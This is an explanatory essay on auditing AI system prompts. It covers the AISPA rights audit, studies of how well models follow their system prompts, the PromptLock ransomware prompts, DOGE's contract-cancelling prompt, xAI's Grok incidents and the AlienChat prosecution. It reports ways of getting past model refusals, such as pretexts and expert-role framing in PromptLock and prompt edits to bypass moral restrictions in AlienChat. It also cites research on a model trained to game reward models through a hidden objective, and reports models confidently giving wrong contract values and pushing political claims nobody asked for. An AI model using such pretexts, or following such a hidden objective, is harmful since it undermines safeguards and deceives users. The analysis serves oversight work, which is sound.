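Anyone can read the kettle template in a minute and get a fair idea of what it is for. The leaked Claude prompts average about 20,000 words, and two people who read all of one might remember quite different parts. To read prompts this long systematically, auditors divide them into small pieces and ask the same questions about each.

The results depend on how much text is labeled at a time. Patsakis and colleagues gave each paragraph a single topic, so a safety rule in the middle of a paragraph about tools counted as text about tools. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) analyzed 41 prompts line by line, then used a language model to extend this to 1,309. They sorted the instructions into seven topics, including the assistant's role, its style of communication and safety. Before the automatic sorting, they removed web addresses,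 version numbers and dates. That makes sense for counting topics, but an investigator should keep these details. SentinelLABS, for example, estimated MalTerminal's age from an old web address.

A list of topics also doesn't show whose interests an instruction serves. "Always admit that you are an AI" and "Never admit that you are an AI" are both about identity, but only the first helps the user. Lin and colleagues designed AISPA, an audit published in July 2026, to record this difference.

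### How the AISPA audit works

Lin and colleagues divide a prompt into spans that each give a single instruction. A span is usually one sentence, but they merge neighbouring sentences that have the same intent.

They then set aside core product logic, meaning any instruction the product needs to do its job. In their example, an assistant has a tool for remembering users' preferences. The instruction to use the tool is core logic, so they don't audit it. If the same sentence also forbids the assistant to store private information, they audit that part.

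Auditors check the remaining spans against eight dimensions, which Lin and colleagues connect to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under each dimension, a span can be protective of users (+1), problematic (−1) or irrelevant. These examples paraphrase instructions from real products:

| Dimension | Protective | Problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply that you have a human body | Never say that you are an AI |
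| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Ignore a trigger that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Tell users when other people will see their data | Work users' information into replies without explanation |
| Safety of actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command's expected output is missing, assume it worked |
| User agency | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation somewhere new, unasked |
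| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention | Respond to a user's distress before anything else | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness | Stay polite and neutral | Consider yourself free to offend |

The labels go through three rounds of review. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each prompt once per dimension and proposes labels, with instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Trained annotators then reject weak proposals and add spans the model missed. Finally, three experts review what remains and keep a problematic label only if all three agree. Lin and colleagues set this stricter standard because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation.

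### Results for 88 products

A span can count under several dimensions, so Lin and colleagues count each pairing of a span with a dimension as one entry. They found 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones. All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, and 34 (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. Only 21 products (23.9%) had protective instructions in all eight dimensions, and 14 of those were general chatbots.

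Problems with user agency were the most common, affecting 18.2% of products. Many came from coding assistants and other agents instructed to carry out a plan without asking the user first. An auditor who sets core logic aside could reasonably exclude such an instruction if people buy the tool to work unattended, but the same instruction works against users who expect to be consulted. The auditor therefore needs some idea of what a product is for before reading its prompt.

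Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers are paying more attention to protecting users. But the average prompt also grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3.

The experts found another 29 spans, from 15 products, worrying but not clearly problematic. They found four patterns among these. Some instructions encouraged the model to pass for a person, in one case telling it to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being". Some encouraged emotional attachment, for instance by forbidding the assistant to suggest ending a conversation. Some let users override the assistant's default behaviour, which gives them more control but may also let them switch off protections. Others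 loosened the limits on content, sometimes for political reasons such as avoiding "woke" answers.

These cases could substantially change the main result. If the experts had called all of them problematic, between 34 and 49 products would have had a problematic instruction, depending on how many of the 15 products were already among the 34. The upper figure is more than half the sample.

### How far to trust the labels

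All 88 prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in another collection and found one for 50 of them. Only 22 of those 50 overlapped by more than 70% with the second copy. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to version changes and to tool descriptions that some collectors leave out. For the 38 prompts without a second copy, they relied on the collectors' own checks. A developer could therefore reasonably dispute an entry by saying that the product never contained the sentence.

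There is little evidence that different people would assign the same labels. Six annotators labelled the same 20 spans for practice and reached an agreement of 0.933, but Lin and colleagues do not name the statistic. About 97% of the final entries are protective. If the practice spans were similar, 20 of them would contain fewer than one problematic span on average, so the score is almost no evidence that the annotators agreed about problematic instructions, the kind that could embarrass a company.

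After the practice round, each annotator worked alone on a share of the prompts. The three experts then met to decide the final labels. Unanimity after a discussion is weaker evidence than three matching judgments made separately, because one expert can persuade the others.

The reviewers also knew which company each prompt came from, because the model received the company's name and the annotators' screen grouped prompts by company. Anthropic, which makes the model that proposed the labels, had the best results, with an average of 62.3 protective entries and 0.1 problematic ones per product. The human reviews reduce the risk of favouritism, and Anthropic's prompts are long enough to contain many protective instructions anyway. Removing the names would still have been a sensible precaution, though many prompts mention the product in their text.

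The abstract reports an audit of 3,249 instructions, but the results section reports 2,420 entries from 1,818 spans. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. The larger number may come from an earlier round, before reviewers rejected some of the proposals. The correct denominator for a rate is 2,420, because the 74 problematic entries belong to that total.

### The scheme applied to five lines

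Suppose the kettle shop also sells water filters by subscription and has a second assistant for those customers. Its invented prompt has five lines:

```
1. You are Sam, who looks after subscriptions at {shop_name}.
2. Use end_subscription to cancel when a customer asks.
3. Before cancelling, offer a free month. If they refuse, offer it again.
4. Never say that you are a computer program.
5. If a customer mentions money trouble, cancel at once without a fee.
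```

An auditor might label them like this:

| Line | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant needs a role, though a human name may mislead people | Excluded, with the name perhaps a grey area |
| 2 | The assistant cannot do its job without it | Excluded |
| 3 | It makes leaving harder, but shops often make such offers | Problematic for user agency, if all three experts agree |
| 4 | It hides that the customer is talking to software | Problematic for identity transparency |
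| 5 | It spares people who are short of money | Protective for harm prevention and for user agency |

Say one expert regards line 3 as ordinary salesmanship. The label then fails the unanimity rule, and the audit records two protective entries and one problematic one. Lin and colleagues also calculate a balance for each prompt:

```
(protective − problematic) ÷ (protective + problematic)
```

For this prompt the balance is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. If the shop added four stock sentences about accuracy, politeness, privacy and security, the balance would rise to 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, but customers would find it just as hard to leave. The new sentences might not change the replies either. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) points out that models do not always act on the values stated in their system prompts. A score that is so easy to inflate would be a poor basis for the certificates that Lin and colleagues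 want independent auditors to award.

The scheme is more useful for finding sentences that deserve attention than for working out what the assistant is for. It excludes lines 1 and 2, which state the purpose most plainly. It also labels each line separately, although some of the best evidence comes from reading lines together. "At once" in line 5 makes sense only if cancelling normally takes longer, so whoever wrote it probably knew that the offers in line 3 delay people. To learn the purpose, an analyst should read the whole prompt in order, including the excluded lines.

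Even then, the analyst has only the developer's claim that `end_subscription` ends a subscription. The function could instead send the customer a form to print and post.

### Pretexts

A developer writes a prompt to get a model to do something, and the prompt does not have to be true to work. The sick mother in Windsurf's prompt, for example, was invented as an incentive. A developer has a stronger reason to include false statements if the real purpose might make a model refuse.

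One of the prompts that SentinelLABS found in PromptLock, the LLM-enabled ransomware that turned out to be university research, contains a similar pretext. It is a request for code to upload files to a remote server, supposedly to back them up. An analyst who had only that prompt would take PromptLock for a backup tool.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe ransomware they built that sends requests to a language model. They worded each request to look legitimate, and the model received one task at a time, never the whole plan. The surrounding program connected the tasks by listing the files on the computer, having the model pick out the sensitive ones, and passing that selection to the steps that copied, encrypted or destroyed them. The last step was a ransom note. An analyst who read all the prompts would notice the request for the note, but would need the code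 to establish that the files in the "backup" were the ones the program had selected for their value to a blackmailer.

The pretexts did not always work. In one step, the program requested code to print the contents of certain files, supposedly to check them for personal information. The smaller of the two open models tested completed this step in at least 90% of runs. The larger one often refused, and completed it in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of computer. In one refusal, its written reasoning identified the request as a way to take private data. That request included the actual file names, which are missing from the template in the program, so the filled prompt was more revealing than the template, as with PROMPTSPY.

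A prompt's wording can have more than one reading even when the people who wrote it have explained it. Several of PromptLock's prompts cast the model as a cybersecurity expert. SentinelLABS took this as a way to get sensitive requests past the model's safety controls. Raz and colleagues, who wrote the prompts, describe it as preparing the model to reason about sensitive data and an attacker's aims. Both could be right, since the same words can serve both purposes.

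When the code shows that a prompt's stated reason is a pretext, the developer probably expected the model to object. An openly harmful request would not reveal that expectation. LameHug's prompts contained no such pretext. PromptLock shows that a developer can expect an objection without planning a crime.

### Who wrote PromptLock

The researchers worked at New York University and wanted to know whether such an attack was feasible. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that they uploaded the program to VirusTotal during their final tests. ESET found it there in August 2025 and knew nothing about its origin except that the uploader was in the United States. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team had not clearly marked the file as academic work.

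iTnews also reports that ESET attributed the program to malicious developers, and Washington Square News (2025) gives a similar account. ESET (2025) was more careful in its own report, which describes PromptLock as probably a proof of concept or a work in progress. ESET had not seen it in any attack, and the function for destroying files seemed to be missing. Both clues came from outside the prompts. They would also have fitted a criminal's half-finished program, so ESET could not have settled the question from the file.

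NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that the program does not work outside a laboratory. An analyst could not learn this from a prompt that asks for a ransom note.

ESET added the researchers' explanation to its report on 3 September 2025, but a later analysis of the program leaves it out. About a year after the discovery, *AI Meets Ransomware*, written by Dongaonkar for the security company SonicWall, examined a copy whose digital fingerprint matches one on SentinelLABS's list of PromptLock files. The analysis describes uploads to "the attacker's infrastructure" and does not mention the university. It is useful as a description of what the code does, but it would mislead a reader about who made the program and why.

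### Prompts for cancelling veterans' contracts

Wording can reveal much more when a developer has nothing to hide from the model. In February 2025 an executive order gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had tens of thousands. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used a language model to mark which of them to cancel, or "munch". ProPublica (2025) reported that the program marked more than 2,000.

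ProPublica obtained the code from a source and published the prompts with comments from experts. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the passages, which make clear that the program was meant to find contracts to cancel. The prompts instruct the model to spare direct patient care and mark anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", along with diversity programmes and work the department's own employees could easily do. For one type of open-ended contract, they instruct it to "be more aggressive about termination" unless the contract was for core medical services or processing benefits.

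The wording also preserves some of the prompt's history. A passage of clarifications "based on past analysis errors" has three items, numbered 2 to 4, and each makes more contracts munchable. ProPublica noticed that the prompt had no such corrections in the other direction. This is good evidence that the team worried about missing contracts it could cut. Lavingia's explanation supports this, since he thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. He guessed that item 1 was missing because he had disagreed with it. The evidence is a little less one-sided than it looks, because the prompt also lists 17 kinds of audit and inspection to spare, and some of those may have started as corrections too.

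Experts could predict trouble from the prompt's wording alone. The prompt doesn't define a "necessary" consultant or a diversity programme. One line is an instruction to distinguish medical from psychosocial support, but it doesn't specify which to keep.

The prompt also has no instruction for a contract that the model can't make sense of. In one case the model wrote "not found" for every detail and marked the contract for cancellation anyway, assuming it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. A careful reader could have spotted the missing instruction, but could not have known that the model would treat a lack of information as a reason to cancel, because no one had written that rule.

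The code contained a limit that changes how to read the rest. Where the prompt introduces the text of the contract, the template has this gap:

```
{text[:10000]}
```

The prompt includes only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model judged each one by its opening pages. A note beside the placeholder for the text gives the reason as staying within token limits. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the department already had a contract for it.

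The model marked very few contracts because of diversity programmes, although the published passages mention them three times. The repetition could mislead a reader into thinking that cutting them was the program's main job. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract are very unlikely to mention such things. An instruction to consider whether maintenance prices seemed reasonable had the same problem. The vaguer instructions about distance from patient care and work that employees could do themselves had far more effect, and the model gave employees' ability to do the work as a reason in a third of cases.

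Some faults appeared only in the results. The prompt clearly asked for the total value, but the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000.

An AISPA audit would have found little to label here. Nearly every instruction is core logic, because the program only marks contracts. The eight dimensions also concern a product's users, so they leave out the veterans and contractors who had the most to lose but never used the program.

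Neither the prompts nor the code showed who acted on the list. Lavingia said he gave it to the department's employees and that no contract ended without human review. The department described several stages of review, but many people inside it told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), a reporter explains that they approached Lavingia because they thought only he could tell them what his superiors had asked for. The reporters confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, but it might have cancelled some of those without the program.

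## Testing whether the software does what its prompt says

Nobody could have found the wrong contract values in the veterans' case by reading the prompt more carefully. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues conclude that oversight requires testing what prompts do as well as reading them.

A model's reply depends on its training and other influences as well as its instructions. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that a model learns from examples, rather than being programmed, to give the system prompt priority. It learns this imperfectly. Other layers of the prompt stack, or the conversation so far, may conflict with the instruction. The reply also depends on chance, because the software that runs a model usually picks each word partly at random. Ruth could send the same message twice and get a replacement offer the first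 time and a refund the second.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a study of prompts that combine many instructions, notes that no error appears when a model drops an instruction. The study therefore had to check every reply against every instruction, and an auditor has to do something similar.

### Running the software with and without the sentence

Ruth complained that the kettle shop's assistant wears customers down. If the model followed the refund rule as most people would read it, the assistant would offer a refund to everyone who asked twice. An auditor can test whether it does, and whether the rule is the cause when it doesn't.

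Suppose the auditor writes messages for 500 imaginary customers, each of whom asks for a refund twice, and runs them through a copy of the shop's software that can't move real money. The auditor then deletes "Offer a refund only if the customer asks twice" from the prompt, changes nothing else, and runs the same messages again.

| Invented test | No refund offer after two requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
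| With the sentence | 60 of 500 | 12% |
| Without the sentence | 15 of 500 | 3% |

The difference is 9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some difference, so the auditor works out how large the uncertainty is:

```
standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500 + 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.016
95% interval   = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.016 ≈ 0.06 to 0.12
```

The sentence probably raises the rate by 6 to 12 points. The auditor can attribute the increase to the sentence because nothing else changed between the two runs. The wording doesn't describe this effect, since two requests are supposed to be enough and all of these customers made two. Perhaps the model did not treat "I'm sending it back" as a request. The auditor could read the 60 conversations to find out.

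This calculation treats the 500 conversations as independent. If the auditor had written only 50 scripts and run each ten times, the results would cluster, because a confusing script would tend to go wrong every time. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an analysis in which allowing for related questions made standard errors up to three times larger. An interval three times as wide would run from about −1 to 19 points, so the auditor could no longer rule out that the sentence had no effect.

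Even a solid result is weak evidence about one customer. About 15 of the 60 failures would probably have happened without the sentence. If Ruth asked twice and got no offer, the odds are roughly three to one that the sentence was responsible, assuming the test customers resemble her and the sentence never speeds up a refund.

The result doesn't show purpose, because the auditor would get the same 9 points whether the manager wanted customers to give up, hoped they would try a new kettle, or had copied the sentence from another shop. An email showing that the manager had seen these figures and kept the sentence would be much better evidence of purpose. Causation can still matter a great deal in court, and the defence asked for a test of this kind in the AlienChat case, a Chinese prosecution of a chatbot's developers.

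The result also holds only for the model version the auditor tested. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) measured whether a user's instruction could stop a model from pursuing a payoff. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.05 and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 1.00. If the shop has changed models since Ruth's conversation, the auditor needs to test the old one, which the provider may have withdrawn.

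One advantage of the test is that nobody has to understand the instruction. An auditor who can't read a soft prompt could still remove it and measure what changes.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Deleting a sentence from a prompt removes its meaning but also shortens the prompt. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) shows why that matters. Webson and Pavlick gave models pairs of sentences and had them judge whether the second followed from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates for this task. Some described the task properly, some described a different one, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, and some contained an irrelevant remark, such as a warning against boiling bonito flakes for too long. Others added no words to the sentence pair.

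Given a few worked examples, the models learned just as fast with the irrelevant remarks, such as a cooking tip, as with proper instructions. They usually did far worse with no added words. Comparing proper instructions only with no added words would therefore have made it look as if the models were following the instructions. Misleading instructions often worked too, although every model did worse with at least one kind.

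These models are long obsolete, and the worked examples gave them another way to learn the task. The finding is weak evidence about current assistants, whose makers train them heavily to follow instructions. But the auditor can easily take the precaution of running a third set of conversations in which a harmless sentence, perhaps about the year the shop opened, replaces the refund rule.

Moving a sentence between the system prompt and the user's message can also change the result. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, placing this information in one location or the other. Each model then described all 50 groups. The researchers scored how negative each description was and measured how much the scores varied with the user's stated group. In five of the six models, the scores varied more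 when the information was in the system prompt. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and absent for GPT-4o mini. Claude wrote that centrists propped up inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described their politics neutrally when the user's message gave the same identity.

However, some of the gap may come from a difference in wording rather than position. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. An auditor testing the effect of position should use exactly the same words in both places.

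The test also needs a way to score the replies. A program can check whether the assistant called `issue_refund`, but judging whether it discouraged a customer takes a person or another model. Models can be poor judges. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), when a user contradicts a system prompt, judge models tend to pick the reply that obeys the user. Kutomanov describes a study in which a judge model passed 66% of replies as following all ten of their instructions, while a program that checked the same requirement passed 21%.

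It helps to ask the judge a narrower question. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, gave their judge a detailed scoring guide for each kind of rule, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on all 300 replies that people checked. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should compare its verdicts with people's in the same way, using replies from the product under investigation.

### How often models follow their system prompts

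Tests from 2025 gave little reason to assume that a system prompt controls a model. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simple rules that a program could check, such as writing at least ten sentences. The models followed a single rule between 75% and 91% of the time. When the system prompt gave one rule and the user asked for the opposite, the models followed the system prompt's rule in only 10% to 46% of replies on average, depending on the model.

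Mu and colleagues found that models can fail to follow a prompt even without a conflict. They took the prompt for an adventure game and added up to 20 rules, each requiring certain text in certain circumstances. Every model they tested could follow a few rules, but the pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real prompts they collected contained an average of 5.1 such rules.

Newer models do much better. In 2026, McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations. When a user pressed them to break a rule in the system prompt, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time. The scenarios differ from those in *Control Illusion*, so comparing the figures gives only a rough measure of progress, but the improvement is too large to come from the difference in method alone.

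The average conceals large differences between kinds of rule:

| Rule in the system prompt | How often models kept to it |
|---|---|
| Stay within permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only on permitted targets or with permitted settings | 91.5% |
| Do not use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Include certain details from a record | 68.7% |
| Do not use any tools | 53.2% |

Wording also affected compliance. In 99 scenarios, adding instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. An auditor who tests a paraphrase of the shop's prompt therefore can't assume that the original works equally well. This is another reason to distrust extracted prompts, which are often paraphrases.

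Some models give the system prompt no special weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on pairs of contradictory rules. In one condition, one rule was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message; in the second, both were in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed a rule 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. A developer who carefully placed a rule in that Llama model's system prompt would have made the model less likely to follow it.

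Long prompts remain difficult. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and counted the essays that obeyed every rule. These are the results for three of them:

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 58.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 35.0% |
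| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 9.4% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

A score near zero in the last row doesn't mean that a model ignores most of its rules. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 in only 1.7% of essays. Ruth needs to know how often the assistant follows one particular sentence, so the auditor should measure that rate with the full prompt in place.

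The strongest models now follow individual rules almost as well when a prompt contains more of them. *LIFT* (2026) increased the number of rules in each section of a prompt step by step. With each step, performance on individual rules fell by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and hardly at all for Kimi K3, but by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. A company that switches to a cheaper model may find that its prompt no longer works as before.

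The order of the rules also affects how reliably a model follows them, and the effect varies by model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. A reader therefore can't assume that the rule at the top of a prompt has the most influence.

Models follow instructions even less reliably in long conversations. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), users stated one rule at the start of a conversation and then asked 50 questions. Compliance fell by an average of 26% between the first reply and the last. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. These were users' rules, and most of the models were small or open, so a leading model with a rule in its system prompt may well do better. Still, an auditor who tests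 only first replies could miss this decline, especially in products such as companion chatbots, where conversations go on for weeks.

The prompt now predicts the software's behavior fairly well when the rule is short and clear and the model is a leading one. It is a much weaker predictor when a cheap model has a 20,000-word prompt and the user keeps arguing.

### Behaviour that the prompt never mentions

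If the auditor deletes the refund rule and customers wait just as long as before, another sentence in the prompt, the surrounding code or the model's weights could be causing the wait. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any text.

*PersistBench* (2026) examined how models misuse what they remember about a user. It tested a small sample of cases with three general-purpose system prompts, in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to see whether the prompt was responsible. The choice of prompt made no consistent difference. In one category, GPT-5.2's failure score was 0.58 with all three. None of the prompts was written to cause the failures, and reading them would not have revealed the problem.

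A prompt can also hide behaviours that a model learned in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for unwanted behaviours of this kind. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made them much rarer in Claude models but did not eliminate them. A developer who used the same model with a three-line prompt would see more of these behaviours without having asked for them.

A company can deliberately put a purpose into a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on the company's own examples. The kettle shop could fine-tune a model on thousands of conversations in which its staff talked customers out of refunds, then give it the prompt "Help customers with their returns." That prompt could be genuine, complete and in use, and the auditor could delete it without finding out why the software talks customers out of refunds. The better test would keep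 the prompt and compare the fine-tuned model with the original, using the same arithmetic.

The auditor may not know what behaviour to look for. To study this problem, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate replies during training (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). This included odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. Three identified it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

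The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. They questioned the model, searched the data and used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can recognise as concepts. If a feature related to reward models is active while a model writes a recipe, an investigator has a lead that no prompt would provide. The feature could be active for an innocent reason, so the team still has to confirm the objective by testing the model's behaviour or finding the training examples. This was also one experiment with a planted objective, so it can't establish how often such an audit would succeed on a commercial product.

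Interpretability can also help explain why a model ignored an instruction in its prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B just before it replied to contradictory rules. From this activity they could predict with 97% accuracy which rule the model would follow, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and its wording alone. On a smaller set of four conflicts, altering the activity raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. So the model had an internal signal for the outcome, even though it nearly always followed the user. The rules concerned matters such as format and tense, and the method can predict which instruction the model will follow but can't show whether the model has an aim of its own.

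All of this requires access to the model's weights. An auditor can get them for an open model but will usually depend on the provider for a commercial one. The training data is often easier to understand than the weights. A regulator who suspects the kettle shop could demand the conversations it used for fine-tuning, which are ordinary text.

### Instructions that the model ignores

Suppose the shop's prompt contains "never mention the legal deadline", but a test shows that the assistant mentions the deadline just as often with the sentence as without it. The shop could fairly reply that the sentence harmed nobody, but not that it is meaningless. A manager who tells staff to hide customers' rights has still given the order even if the staff refuse. The shop chose the words of its prompt but could only influence the replies, so the prompt may be better evidence of what the shop wanted.

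The evidence of intent is stronger if the shop kept revising the sentence to make it work. If the sentence first appears in lower case, then in capitals, then with a warning to ignore customers who object, that would suggest somebody noticed the failures and wanted to fix them. The evidence is weaker if the sentence came with a borrowed template, or if the developers tested it, saw that it did nothing and forgot to remove it.

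Software can also fail to follow good instructions. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues call a prompt a "compliance illusion" when it appears to satisfy a rule but the system's behaviour does not. For example, the shop might write "Always tell customers about their legal rights" but use a model that rarely does so.

An auditor should give a bad instruction that the software ignores more weight as evidence of intent than a good one it ignores. A company that expects an inspection has a reason to put good instructions in its prompt, whether or not they work. It has hardly any reason to write an incriminating instruction unless it wants the model to obey it.

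## Proving a person's intention from a prompt

Suppose the kettle shop's prompt does contain "never mention the legal deadline", and a regulator wants to know who is to blame. The regulator has to establish who wrote the sentence, who approved it, who knew it was there, and what those people expected the assistant to do.

The prompt would read the same whether or not the people responsible for it had planned to cheat customers. Suppose a developer, Tom, wrote it, his manager, Priya, approved the change, and the shop's owner has never looked at a prompt. Tom may have thought he was stopping the assistant from giving bad legal advice. Priya may have approved forty new lines after reading three of them. The owner may have told them both to reduce refunds without asking how they would do it.

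Other records can help, though each has its own weakness:

| Question | Useful records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Version history | It identifies an account, which several people may share |
| Who approved it? | Reviews of changes | A reviewer may approve a long change without reading every line |
| Who knew of it? | Messages, complaints, test reports | People don't read everything they receive |
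| What did they expect? | Drafts, notes giving reasons, test results they had seen | Someone who expects an inspection may write notes to suit it |

How much of this the regulator must prove depends on the law. Some offences require proof that a person wanted a result, while others require only that the person knew it was likely or ignored an obvious risk. Some consumer rules don't require any particular state of mind, so the assistant's replies may be enough. A prompt is better evidence of what somebody wanted than of what they knew, because Tom could write the sentence and never find out whether the assistant followed it.

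### When the author is unclear

Developers often copy prompts from one another. If the shop took its whole template from another company, the refund rule shows only that somebody at the shop chose the template and left the rule in.

But finding the source of a copied prompt can also strengthen the case against the copier. Suppose the original read "Offer a refund if the customer asks." Somebody at the shop must then have added "only" and "twice", the two words Ruth is complaining about. Without the original, an investigator might have dismissed the sentence as borrowed text.

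When a model wrote the prompt, the best evidence of a person's intent may be the request that produced it. Priya might have asked a model for "a friendly returns assistant" or for "a returns assistant that keeps refunds below 5%". Either request could produce the same refund rule, but only the second shows that she wanted fewer refunds.

Some tools try hundreds of prompts and keep whichever scores best. If Tom set such a tool to minimise refunds, it could produce "never mention the legal deadline" without anyone having thought of it. His choice of score would still be evidence of what he wanted. Whether he read the winning prompt before using it would be a separate question. Guo and Wang argue in *Responsible Insiders* that prompt engineers should keep meaningful human control over tools of this kind. By that standard, Tom would be at fault for not reading the result, but the fault would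 be carelessness rather than a plan to deceive customers.

Layered instructions also make intention hard to prove, because nobody may have intended their combined effect. For example, the shop's prompt might tell the assistant to explain replacements, then postage, then refunds, while the model's provider has added an instruction to keep replies under 50 words. Customers might then never hear about refunds, even though both instructions are innocent and the shop and the provider may not have seen each other's.

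### xAI's unauthorised changes

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

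The changed prompt could show that someone had instructed Grok on the subject, which would make an accident of training a much less likely explanation. It couldn't show whether the person who made the change acted alone. Calling the change "unauthorised" means that nobody approved it, which only xAI's own records could confirm.

xAI gave a precise time for the change, so it presumably had a log, and such logs usually identify an account. But the company did not disclose who was responsible (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, 2025) or what happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

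An investigator would want to see the log entry, the account's permissions and the person's messages from the preceding days. If a senior manager had privately messaged the employee to ask for the change and told them to skip the review, the change would still have broken the company's procedure, but it would not have been the act of a rogue employee. There is no public evidence that this happened at xAI, but outsiders cannot rule it out, and the company has an obvious interest in the explanation it gave.

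The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February. If both accounts are accurate, the company had known for about three months that somebody could change Grok's instructions without permission, and any new precautions it took did not prevent another such change. That is some evidence that its managers were careless, but it is hardly evidence that they wanted Grok to talk about genocide.

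After the May incident, xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. The public history there shows when the published wording changed, but it can't show who first asked for a sentence or why.

xAI also removed a directive from Grok's prompt in July 2025, after the antisemitic posts in which the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, is quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) as doubting that models "precisely understand their system prompts". This matters for the question of what the author expected. A person who tells a chatbot not to worry about giving offence may want blunt opinions on politics and be appalled by what comes back. The excuse gets weaker once the person has seen the replies. Someone who reads them and leaves the line in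 place has accepted the result, even if they didn't foresee it.

### The AlienChat prosecution

In the AlienChat case, there was little doubt about who had changed the prompts. The dispute was over why they had made the changes and what effect the changes had.

AlienChat was a Chinese app that offered young people intimate companionship with AI characters. It launched in mid-2023 and used language models from outside China. By April 2024, when users reported it to the authorities and police arrested its developers, it had more than 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

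In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two people of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. According to the summary of the judgment in 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the court found that the defendants had set out to build software that could give users obscene content, and that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the models' moral restrictions.

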